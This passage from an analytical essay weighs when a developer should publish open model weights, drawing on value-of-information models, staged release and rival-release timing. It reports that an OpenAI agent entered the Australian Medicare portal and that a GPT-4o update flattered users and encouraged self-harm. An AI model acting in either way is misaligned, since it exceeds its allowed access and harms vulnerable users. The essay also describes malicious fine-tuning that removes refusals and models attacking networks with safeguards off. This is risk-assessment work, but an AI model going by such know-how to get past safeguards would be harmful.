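Defenders of monitoring can reply that a release decision does not need a complete forecast of harm. Even blocked attempts show which kinds of harm people want to cause, and the skill of the people making them indicates who would gain from a copy without safeguards. When the model tries to help and gets the answer wrong, that is evidence of its limits, and much of that evidence applies to the open version until someone improves the model.

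This reply is largely right, especially about bad news. Most of the biases above make the hosted service look safer than open weights would be. If a developer finds that people are getting serious help with an attack despite its filters, it has good reason to expect that a version without filters would give at least as much help. Silence is weaker evidence about open weights, because it could mean that nobody tried, that the filters worked, or that the people who posed a threat weren't using the service.

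Expert judgement can partly make up for outcomes that nobody can observe. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies how to predict neurological recovery when treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery doctors can observe. It assesses predictions against known outcomes where these exist, and otherwise against experts' judgements of what would have happened. Specialists could similarly estimate what an unfiltered answer to a refused request would have added. These estimates would be guesses, so the developer should report them separately from observed harm.

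Any of this works only if the developer has kept the right records. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says that anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects were seen" should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed for how long. To answer the equivalent questions about misuse, a monitoring programme would have to record:

- how much traffic it checked, over what dates, and how much it could not see because of resellers or customers whose data it does not keep;
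- every serious attempt it identified, including blocked ones, with enough of the exchange for a specialist to judge it later;
- whether the model refused, tried and failed, or gave real help;
- the user's apparent skill before the model helped, with the reasons for that judgement;
- which version of the model and which safeguards were running, and when either changed;
- the number of attempts that the developer expected from a dangerous model and from a safe one, written down before the count began.

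The developer would also have to measure the error rates of its monitoring. Staff can send in realistic misuse attempts without warning the investigators and count how many the investigators catch. They can also reread a random sample of the traffic that raised no alarm. Neither check covers attackers who never use the service, so the developer would still need a separate estimate of their number.

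## Can tests or staged access supply the evidence sooner?

A developer can gather evidence before attackers appear in its logs by attacking its own model, paying for an experiment, or opening the model to a limited group first. Some of these methods take weeks instead of months.

Evidence about a release has three sources. Some arrives with time whatever the developer does, such as news of an attack that used a rival's model. Some comes from tests, which take staff, computing power and some time. The rest appears only after release, when outsiders can retrain the weights. User logs take both time and effort, because they build up slowly and somebody has to read them.

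A quick test can be worth more than better evidence that takes longer. Suppose a test in the running example catches 40% of dangerous models, gives a false alarm for 5% of safe ones, and takes a fifth of the waiting period, so its delay cost is 2 instead of 10. QOV is then (51 × 0.4) − (81 × 0.05) = 16.35, and the developer gains 14.35 over releasing now. The developer would gain 11.45 from monitoring that catches half of dangerous models but takes the whole period.

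The developer can also run the test and then keep monitoring. If the test finds nothing, the chance of danger falls from 10% to about 6.6%. Monitoring for the rest of the period is then worth about 12.5, which exceeds the remaining delay cost of 8, so the developer should keep waiting. This assumes that monitoring still catches half of the dangers that the test missed. If both methods miss the same dangers, monitoring after a clean test adds only false alarms.

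### When only release can teach

Arrow and Fisher assumed that evidence arrives with time. Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, study the case where some evidence depends on acting. In their model, a planner who develops more is more likely to learn.

Suppose only release could show whether the model in the running example is dangerous. Waiting would then be worth 30 and releasing now 40, so the developer should release, although what it learned would come too late to inform this decision.

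The answer changes if the developer can release just a part. As Attanasi and Montesano recount, two papers from 1984, by Freeman and by Miller and Lad, showed that when only development produces information, a planner should always develop at least a little. Fisher and Hanemann clarified the result in 1987. If any development reveals the truth, a planner who develops a tiny piece gets nearly the full benefit of the information, while one who preserves everything gets none. The prospect of learning then favours developing a little over developing nothing.

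Suppose the developer could release a tenth of the model, with a tenth of the benefits and a tenth of the harm, and learn the truth about the whole. It would gain 1 during the waiting period and an expected 81 from releasing the rest if the model is safe. It would also have a 10% chance of losing 51, a tenth of the net loss of 510, which is an expected loss of 5.1. The total is 76.9, close to the 81 expected from waiting and learning the truth without releasing anything.

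Attanasi and Montesano doubt that a tiny step usually teaches so much. Felling a few trees reveals little about whether a species will die out. Let the chance of learning the truth therefore equal the share released, *x*. With chance *x* the developer learns and gets 81 − 41*x*. Otherwise it releases the rest anyway and gets 30 + 10*x*. Weighting the two by their chances gives

30 + 61x − 51x²,

which peaks at about 48 when the developer releases 60% of the model. Without any learning, it would have released everything for 40.

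Attanasi and Montesano call this difference of about 8 the testing value, the gain from being able to learn by acting, on top of any information that arrives by itself. They point out that it can make a planner preserve more, as it does here, where the developer now holds back 40%. They were surprised to find that testing value also rises with the chance that information arrives anyway. In the example, a 10% chance of outside evidence raises it from 8.2 to 9.2, because the developer can use evidence from either source to decide about the part it has kept.

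The nearest equivalent to a partial release is to publish a smaller version of the model, since publishing 60% of the weights would not produce 60% of the effects. A smaller version limits the harm, but a danger may appear only above a certain level of capability. In that case, developers would learn little about the full model from years of experience with the smaller one.

### Should the prospect of learning speed adoption up or slow it down?

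Economists have used the same distinction to give conflicting advice about AI in general. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that uncertainty about harm resolves over time even without adoption, and they recommend delay. Gans (2024) calls this lab learning in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. He replaces it with learning by doing, in which the chance of discovering a harm equals the rate of adoption, so no harms are discovered without adoption.

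His results depend on whether society can reverse adoption and on whether the planner is an optimist, who expects the benefits to exceed the damage, or a pessimist. Each entry compares the best rate of early adoption with the best rate if nobody could learn anything.

| | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist |
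| Lab learning | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

The running example behaves the same way when release is irreversible and the chance of learning equals the share released. If the chance of danger is 10%, the developer is an optimist, and the prospect of learning lowers the best early release from 100% to 60%. If it is 20%, the developer is a pessimist, and the prospect of learning raises the best early release from zero to about 36%.

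Gans is right that some harms appear only in use, particularly where people adapt their behaviour to the technology. But people also use a model through a hosted service, and the developer can withdraw that access. His strongest argument for speed therefore supports opening a hosted service early and widely, much more than it supports publishing weights.

He also assumes that wider use reveals harm. With open weights it may not, because nobody can see most of the use. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that the larger of OpenAI's two open models has more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face, and that researchers struggle to find out what people do with such models. A developer could therefore release weights to learn about their harms, learn very little, and be unable to reverse the release.

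### Attacking the model before anyone else can

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested the larger of the gpt-oss models, the open models it delayed in July 2025. OpenAI's researchers modified the model as they thought an attacker would, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. Other developers had tended to report how often an open model refused harmful requests, which is of little help once users can train the refusals away.

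The researchers imagined an attacker who had expertise in machine learning, suitable data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model to comply with harmful requests. It then refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. Next, they tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on specialist questions and web browsing, and for cybersecurity, on 264 hacking challenges.

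They compared the results with those of o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" danger threshold in both fields. The other comparisons were with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

In biology, the modified model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than R1 with browsing. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In cybersecurity, the extra training hardly helped. Neither o3 nor any version of the modified model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

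Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capability already available in open models, but would not substantially advance it. They say their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

Some of the study's weaknesses make gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was. The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm but not the rival open models, which an attacker could also have improved. Other weaknesses make gpt-oss look less dangerous. The researchers used limited training data and simple software tools, while a real attacker can keep adding better tools for as long as the weights circulate. Most of the tests were also harmless substitutes for the tasks that matter.

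Even so, hosted monitoring could not have produced this evidence, because it concerns a version without safeguards. OpenAI also obtained it without publishing anything. However, it applies to only one model, and Wallace and colleagues thought that even small open models might eventually reach the "High" threshold if progress continued.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A model can answer an expert's question correctly and still be little use to a beginner in the laboratory. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that by early 2025 o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Nobody knew at the time whether that ability would help a novice do the laboratory work.

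Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They made a harmless stand-in. The study randomly gave participants access to either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each person was in.

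The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The group with models did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

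Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI making success modestly less likely, having no effect, or making it more than two and a half times as likely. The estimate is for a single typical task, and the trial left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory.

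The trial was too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of success. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. They calculate that, at the completion rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

That figure works like a detection rate. Suppose a dangerous model is one that doubles a novice's odds, and the trial has the conventional false-alarm rate of 5%. A result like this one should then lower a 10% chance of danger to about 7%. Such a trial would still have a QOV of about 14, enough to justify a delay cost of 10, but its result would fall well short of proving the model safe.

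### What the trial leaves open

The participants used models from mid-2025, and the results came out in February 2026, about six months after the last session. A developer that commissions its own trial would learn the result sooner, but eight weeks of laboratory work is still long enough for a new model to come out, as GPT-5 did during this trial.

Whether newer models would help more depends on why the old ones helped so little. If novices failed because they lacked manual skill, better advice would make little difference. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' transcripts with colleagues from SecureBio and RAND, a policy research institute. They found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that models from 2026 were more accurate. Lack of manual skill was therefore not the only obstacle, and the trial's result may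 already be less reassuring than it was. Another laboratory trial would be needed to show how much the better advice helps.

The effect was already large for work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the novices who used them, so uplift could grow as people learn to use the same model better. This matters for weights that remain in circulation for years.

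The trial also provides no evidence about experts, who can spot bad advice and ask better questions. All five biological cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 involved working scientists. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

Despite its flaws, the trial changed forecasters' estimates of biological risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, those estimates moved much closer together after forecasters saw the results and one another's forecasts. Forecasters also predicted that if a repeat of the study found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. A developer that likewise doubled its own estimate, from 10% to 20%, would cross the 15% break-even point and keep the model hosted. A repeat with current models could therefore change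 a decision, which is necessary for waiting to have any QOV.

### Test first, then approve or withdraw

Tests before release leave out ordinary users. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a rule that brings them in gradually. A regulator first decides whether a new AI system is safe enough for immediate release. If this is too uncertain, the regulator requires a beta test, which is a trial release to a limited number of users, and sets that number. It then uses the results to decide whether to approve the system for everyone or order the developer to withdraw it.

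The paper argues for limiting the number of users rather than taxing the harm because, in its model, developers are more optimistic about risk than the rest of society. A developer that expects no harm expects to pay no tax, so the tax does not restrain it. The regulator could correct for this if it knew what the developer believed, but such a tax gives the developer a reason to misreport its beliefs. Limits on the number of users work even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes.

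A test with more users is more likely to reveal something. In the model, the chance of learning is (μ/κ)^α, where μ is the number of users, κ is the number needed to be certain of learning, and α is between 0 and 1. If α is one half, testing with a quarter of κ gives a 50% chance of learning. Small tests therefore give a higher chance of learning per user, and the regulator enlarges the test until the extra information no longer justifies exposing more people.

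Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the developer can reverse the first release and that the release does no more harm once reversed. Hosted access comes close to meeting this assumption. *Open Technical Problems* reports that in April 2025 OpenAI restored an earlier version of its hosted GPT-4o model after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

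Approval is harder to apply to open weights because a regulator cannot withdraw them after they are published. Guerreiro and colleagues compare their rule with the trial schemes that regulators run for financial products and driverless cars, but a regulator can still suspend a financial product or take a fleet off the road after approving it. Their model has only two periods, so nobody in it needs to withdraw a system after approving it.

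A decision to release weights should therefore require more than a positive expected value. In the running example, a clean test lowered the chance of danger to 6.6%. Release would have an expected value well above zero, so the two-stage rule would approve it. But another round of monitoring was worth 12.5 and cost 8, so the developer would do better to wait for that round as well. With a hosted product, the regulator could approve first and keep learning afterward.

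A beta test of a hosted service also doesn't test the effects of releasing the weights, because its users cannot retrain the model or remove its filters. A developer can partly fix this by letting vetted outsiders fine-tune the model on its own servers with the filters off, but vetting excludes the people the developer is most worried about.

| Question before release | Best available source | What remains uncertain |
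|---|---|---|
| Does the model have faults that ordinary use exposes? | Hosted beta test | Faults that later modifications introduce |
| What can it do without its safeguards? | Hostile fine-tuning by the developer or vetted outsiders | Methods and tools that nobody has invented yet |
| Does it help novices with physical work? | Randomised laboratory trial | Skilled users, newer tools and small effects |
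| Who would misuse a private copy? | User logs and outside intelligence | Attackers who avoid monitored services |
| How will thousands of strangers modify it? | Experience with earlier open models | Anything specific to this model |

### How long developers have left between access and weights

Some developers already release in stages. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares five releases by how long the developer took to publish the weights after announcing the model.

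| Model | Days from announcement to full weights | What the public could use in between |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 264 | Smaller versions |
| Kimi K3 | 11 | Hosted access |
| Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss | 0 | Nothing |

Commey chose these releases to show different approaches, so they don't show what is normal. Counting from the announcement also leaves out private testing. For example, OpenAI published gpt-oss on the day it announced the finished model, but only after the July delay and the hostile fine-tuning.

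OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 came close to the partial release that Attanasi and Montesano describe. OpenAI held back the largest version for nearly nine months while people could download and retrain the smaller ones, so it could learn from real modification as well as from its own tests. That delay would also be long enough for several laboratory trials of the kind that Hong and colleagues ran. However, as already mentioned, a smaller model may lack the ability that would make the larger one dangerous.

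Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, opened hosted access at once and published the weights on 27 July. Eleven days of heavy use can expose obvious faults and the first ways around the safeguards, but that leaves little time for investigation. Anthropic's staff spent ten days just mapping the GTG-1002 espionage campaign after detecting it, and OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice that its agent had entered the Australian Medicare portal.

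A short wait can still be worthwhile. Under the earlier assumption, a dangerous model attracts 20 serious attempts at misuse a year and a safe one attracts 4. The chance of at least one attempt in eleven days is then 45% if the model is dangerous and 11% if it is safe. If the developer treats any attempt as an alarm, the QOV is about 14. If a six-month delay lowers the payoff by 10, an eleven-day delay lowers it by about 0.6. But the developer gets this QOV only if it recognises an attempt almost immediately. If it needs 54 days, every alarm comes after the weights are public, and the QOV is zero.

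Long intervals, by contrast, add delay but little further evidence. On the same assumptions, six months of monitoring already had a QOV of about 46 out of a possible 51. Extending it to GPT-2's 264 days could gain at most about 5 and would lose about 4.5 through further delay. A developer that still has doubts after six months would probably learn more from a different kind of test than from monitoring the same logs for longer.

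After a model's weights are published, some people can use it sooner than others. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI, so few people could run or retrain the full model in its first weeks. Commey suggests recording when each group can use a model, as well as when its hosted service opens and when its weights appear. If little misuse is seen in the first month after the weights of a model as large as Kimi K3 are published, that may be only because most people who would misuse it have not yet got it running.

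## How much is waiting worth if others release comparable models?

If another company publishes an equally capable model while the developer waits, people can download that one instead, and what the developer has learned from logs and tests comes too late to matter.

Let *r* be the chance that this happens. In the running example, suppose the substitute appears at the end of the waiting period, can do everything the developer's model can, and is dangerous if and only if that model is. If it appears, the expected result is 90 − 60 = 30, whatever the developer then decides. If it doesn't, the developer can act on its evidence, which adds the QOV to that 30. Waiting is therefore worth

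30 + (1 − r) × QOV,

while releasing now is still worth 40. Waiting is better only if

(1 − r) × QOV > 10,

where 10 is the delay cost. Monitoring that catches half of dangerous models, with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a QOV of 21.45, so the developer should wait only if *r* is below about 53%. If waiting reveals the truth for certain, QOV is 51 and the limit is about 80%.

A substitute that arrives early shortens the time people go without an open model, which reduces the loss from delay. If it is equally likely to arrive at any point in the wait, the limits rise to about 70% and 89%. But the formula overstates the value of waiting because it ignores substitutes that appear after the wait. If a developer finds its model dangerous and keeps it hosted, it prevents the harm only until someone else publishes an equivalent.

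### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. For each day, its researchers took the open model with the highest score on an index that combines many benchmarks, and found the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. This test is generous to open models, and the gap grows to six months if the open model's estimated score must be strictly higher. Epoch also thinks its method may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers do not always release their strongest models.

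In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber capabilities. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months. AISI warns that its results apply only to cyber capabilities, so they provide no estimate for biology.

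Newer estimates of the gap are similar or slightly longer. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so this does not show that the gap has widened since July. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a gap of about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly.

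To apply such figures to the example, suppose comparable open models appear at random times, after four, seven or twelve months on average. The table compares six months of monitoring with the quick test from the previous section, which catches 40% of dangerous models and takes about five weeks.

| Average time until a substitute appears | Chance of one within six months | (1 − r) × QOV, six months of monitoring | (1 − r) × QOV, five-week test |
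|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 78% | 4.8 | 12.1 |
| 7 months | 58% | 9.1 | 13.8 |
| 12 months | 39% | 13.0 | 14.8 |

Monitoring has a delay cost of 10, so it is worthwhile only in the last row. The test has a delay cost of 2 and is worthwhile in all three rows. Competition therefore favours evidence that arrives quickly, even if it is less accurate. If the gap were always exactly four months, a developer at the frontier that waited six months would have a rival before it finished waiting.

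### When does a particular attacker get a substitute?

A measured gap compares the best open model with the best closed one, but an attacker needs only a model good enough for the attack. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. Withholding a stronger model would hardly slow someone planning that attack, because they already have a substitute.

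For a harder attack, a slightly weaker model may be no substitute. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. An open model that only matched GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore have been useless for this task. The test had no human defenders and the models' safeguards were off, so it measures what the models can do under favourable conditions.

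Even a short lag can mean a large difference in ability when models improve quickly. CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyberattacks when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes also tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test of whether a model can develop a complete exploit from a known vulnerability. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported an overall score of 32.2% for Kimi K3, compared with an average of 76.2% for top American models.

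The gap between open and closed models disappears on some tasks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* covers a November 2026 trial by the security firm A Security, in which AI agents attacked web applications containing planted flaws. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model, found 93% of the flaws in every run, more than any of five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. This was a vendor's test, covering one kind of attack and no models from Anthropic.

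An attacker may also lack the hardware to run the best open model. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, a September 2026 Mozilla report put the overall gap between open and closed models at about 4.4 months. The best open model trailed the closed leader by only three points on a widely used index, but the best that fits on one server trailed by 10 points, and the best that fits on one graphics processor by 23. An attacker with a single graphics processor therefore has to wait much longer than 4.4 months for a comparable model.

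A well-funded attacker may not have to wait for a rival developer to release a comparable model. Commey lists other ways to get a comparable capability, including stealing the weights, training a copy on a hosted model's answers, and buying access through an intermediary. If the routes are independent and each has a constant yearly rate of success, their combined rate is the sum of the individual rates. Suppose theft would take four years on average, copying two years, and a rival's release one year. The combined rate is 0.25 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.75 a year, so the attacker gets a substitute after about seven months on average, rather than the year a developer would expect if it tracked only rival releases.

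### Do attackers or defenders wait longer?

The people whom withholding delays also include defenders, such as volunteers who maintain widely used software and hospitals with few security staff. Commey's welfare model gives attackers and defenders separate rates of finding substitutes and compares four policies:

- **Controlled access.** The developer keeps the model hosted or restricts who can use it.
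- **A defender-first window.** Selected defenders get the model immediately, and everyone gets the weights after a set period.
- **Safeguarded open weights.** The developer publishes at once, with default safeguards that skilled users can remove.
- **Minimally restricted open weights.** The developer publishes at once with few safeguards.

Commey's model includes sophisticated attackers, who look for a substitute if they cannot get the weights, and opportunistic attackers, who mostly use whatever is easy to obtain. Under controlled access, sophisticated attackers find a substitute at a yearly rate λ_S and defenders at a rate λ_D, so they wait 1/λ_S and 1/λ_D years on average. The starting values are λ_S = 0.95 and λ_D = 0.70, which give average waits of about 1.05 years for sophisticated attackers and 1.43 years for defenders.

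If future years count for less at a discount rate ρ, a group with rate λ can expect

λ ÷ [ρ × (λ + ρ)]

discounted years with the capability. This rises with λ, so restriction gives sophisticated attackers more time with the capability than defenders exactly when λ_S > λ_D. With Commey's discount rate of 0.35, attackers get 2.09 discounted years and defenders 1.90, a difference of roughly two months.

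The same rates determine who gains more from immediate release. After a year of restriction, an attacker has a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute and a defender has a 50% chance. If the model is equally useful to both, release would add more to the defender's expected capability. The result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than attackers. With rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, the chances are 82% and 22%, so release would add almost four times as much to the attacker's expected capability as to the defender's.

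Commey does not treat the first case as decisive, although people who favour open weights sometimes do. Opportunistic attackers have hardly any substitutes when weights are restricted, so release gives them nearly the full benefit of the model. The same model can also help an attacker more than a defender, who still has to test a fix and persuade people to install it.

### Whether a head start produces any protection

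A defender-first window works only if defenders finish deploying their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a yearly rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the chance of this is

[μ ÷ (μ + λ_S)] × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)).

The first factor is the chance that defenders deploy before a substitute appears, given unlimited time, and the second adjusts for the release date. With a deployment rate of 0.5, a substitution rate of 4 and a one-year window, the chance of success is 11.0%. A longer window would barely help, because even an unlimited one would raise the chance only to 11.1%. At Commey's starting values, a deployment rate (μ) of 2.5 and a substitution rate (λ_S) of 0.95, the chance with a one-year window is about 70%.

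People involved with open models disagree about which case is more realistic. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The formula supports the critic's emphasis on speed, because even a good defence gives hospitals no head start if they install it too late.

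A head start for defenders can justify waiting even if the developer learns nothing. In the running example, waiting without learning loses 10. Suppose protection deployed in time would halve the harm from a dangerous release, reducing expected harm by 30. With Commey's starting rates, a six-month window gives defenders a 60% chance of deploying it in time. The window is then worth about 18, so the developer should wait. In the example with slow defenders and fast attackers, the chance is 11% and the window is worth about 3, so the developer should release.

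### What Commey's results depend on

Commey scored each policy as its total discounted benefits minus the harm and a one-time loss for irreversible effects. Harm grows disproportionately as attackers pull ahead of defenders. With the starting values, a window of 1.72 years scored slightly higher than safeguarded open weights, followed by controlled access and then minimally restricted weights. Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation because it is close to the model's two-year maximum.

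Commey then varied thirteen inputs together across 2,048 combinations.

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it did best |
|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% |

These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs, most of which nobody has measured, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access did best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones, where it was almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%.

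Attackers' access to substitutes also mattered less than the debate about it suggests. Controlled access's share of wins fell from 25.3% in the slowest quarter of attackers' substitution rates to 12.9% in the fastest. The share fell further, from 31.5% to 6.5%, as the assumed benefits of openness rose, and it climbed from 2.5% to 38.2% as opportunistic misuse increased. So even a precise estimate of when a state-sponsored group will get a substitute would leave much of the decision unresolved.

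Commey is the sole author and used AI tools to develop and revise both the paper and its code. The model also contains no learning, which is a larger limitation for this question. The developer commits to a policy at the start, and nobody later discovers whether release is dangerous, so there is no QOV. Delay can still help because it postpones harm and gives defenders time to prepare. A developer that also learns while waiting has an extra reason to delay, which these results leave out. The model allows for a one-time loss from withholding, which the next section examines.

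### Releasing for fear of being overtaken

So far *r* has been fixed, but it depends partly on what rivals expect one another to do. Suppose two developers have equally capable models, both want the best outcome for society, and both can monitor with 50% detection. If both wait, the result is worth 51.45, compared with 40 if they release now. But if each thinks the other has a 60% chance of publishing during the wait, each values waiting at only 30 + (0.4 × 21.45) = 38.6 and releases immediately, even though both would prefer to wait together.

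Economists call this pre-emption, and private gain makes it worse. Waiting together is better than releasing now by only 11.45, so a developer that gained users and prestige worth 12 by publishing first would release even if it were sure the other would wait.

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, models two firms whose products improve with development time, quickly at first and then more slowly. The first to release gets more than half the market. A firm with no rival would release when further improvement no longer made up for the delay. With two firms, each wants to release just before the other, which moves the release date earlier. Qi shows that they release before the date that would be best for society, which is later than even a firm with no rival would choose because firms do not pay for the harm they cause.

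In Qi's equations, pre-emption can greatly shorten the wait before release. Suppose quality approaches its maximum at a rate of 1 a year and the discount rate is 10%. A firm with no rival would release after about 2.4 years, at 91% of maximum quality. If the first firm to release gets 60% of the market, the first release comes after about 8.6 months, at 51% of maximum quality. With a 75% share, it comes after about 3.4 months.

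Qi's paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed and is marked "preliminary and incomplete". It contains at least one apparent mistake. Qi says that both firms release early, but by the paper's own equations the second firm would do better to wait. This may not matter much for weights, because one early release would be enough to cause irreversible harm. Qi's assumption that better models are less harmful matters more. It suits a product whose faults its maker can fix, but a more capable model may be more dangerous to publish. Qi's firms also know in advance how quality and harm will change, so they have nothing to learn by waiting.

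As evidence of pre-emption pressure, Qi cites Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause when safety measures lagged behind capabilities. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that pausing alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals continued. A company that simply wanted to keep going could say the same thing, so his statement doesn't establish that Anthropic was under such pressure.

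### When a larger catastrophe does not deter anyone

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) studies a race between two players to deploy artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. If the system goes wrong, both players suffer equally, whichever of them deployed it. Each player's expected loss from catastrophe is therefore the same whether it goes first or second, so that loss doesn't affect which it prefers.

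Tan's December 2025 draft, *The Suicide Region*, sets out the payoffs. Let *V* be the prize, *I* the cost of deployment, π the chance that the system is safe, and *D* the damage from a catastrophe. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

- Going first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Going second: −(1 − π)D

Each player prefers to go first as soon as πV exceeds *I*, however large *D* is. But deployment has a positive expected value only if πV exceeds *I* + (1 − π)*D*. With a 10% chance of catastrophe, a cost of 10 and damage of 600, players race for any prize above about 11, although deployment is worthwhile only above about 78. If the damage were 6,000, deployment would be worthwhile only above about 678, but players would still race for any prize above about 11. Tan concludes that even a smaller disaster that showed everyone how bad a catastrophe could be would not stop the race. Evidence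 about the size of the harm then has no QOV, because it cannot change what either player does.

This conclusion depends on someone deploying regardless of what the player decides. If the rival would also hold back, waiting avoids the catastrophe for now, and *D* no longer cancels out. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which both sides can keep holding back if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way.

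Publishing weights is also far from winner-takes-all, since people already use open models from Z.ai, DeepSeek, Moonshot and OpenAI side by side. In the example with damage of 600, players would no longer race at an expected loss if whoever came second received at least 46% of the prize. Tan proposes sharing the prize, or making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage.

The results in Tan's working paper have changed between drafts. The December draft's formula for the liability needed to stop the race gives zero when the winner takes everything, but that draft's own payoffs imply at least *D*. The May 2026 draft gives 2*D*. The cancellation is simple algebra and does not depend on this error.

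### What an imperfect substitute leaves

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that open models had narrowed the gap enough to settle the dispute over Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. AISI's results from July suggest that this conclusion was premature. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from November 2025 and February 2026, which predate the jump in capability that AISI saw in Mythos Preview in April 2026. AISI said it could not predict from its results whether open models would make the same jump.

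A weaker substitute leaves the developer with something to decide. If it reproduces a share *s* of both the benefits and the harm, the condition for waiting becomes

(1 − r × s) × QOV > 10.

With 50% detection, a substitute that is certain to appear but has 40% of the effects reduces the value of learning from 21.45 to about 12.9, and the developer should still wait. The developer can't infer *s*, the substitute's share of the effects, from benchmark scores, because a model that solves half as many test problems may enable far less than half the harm, or nearly all of it.

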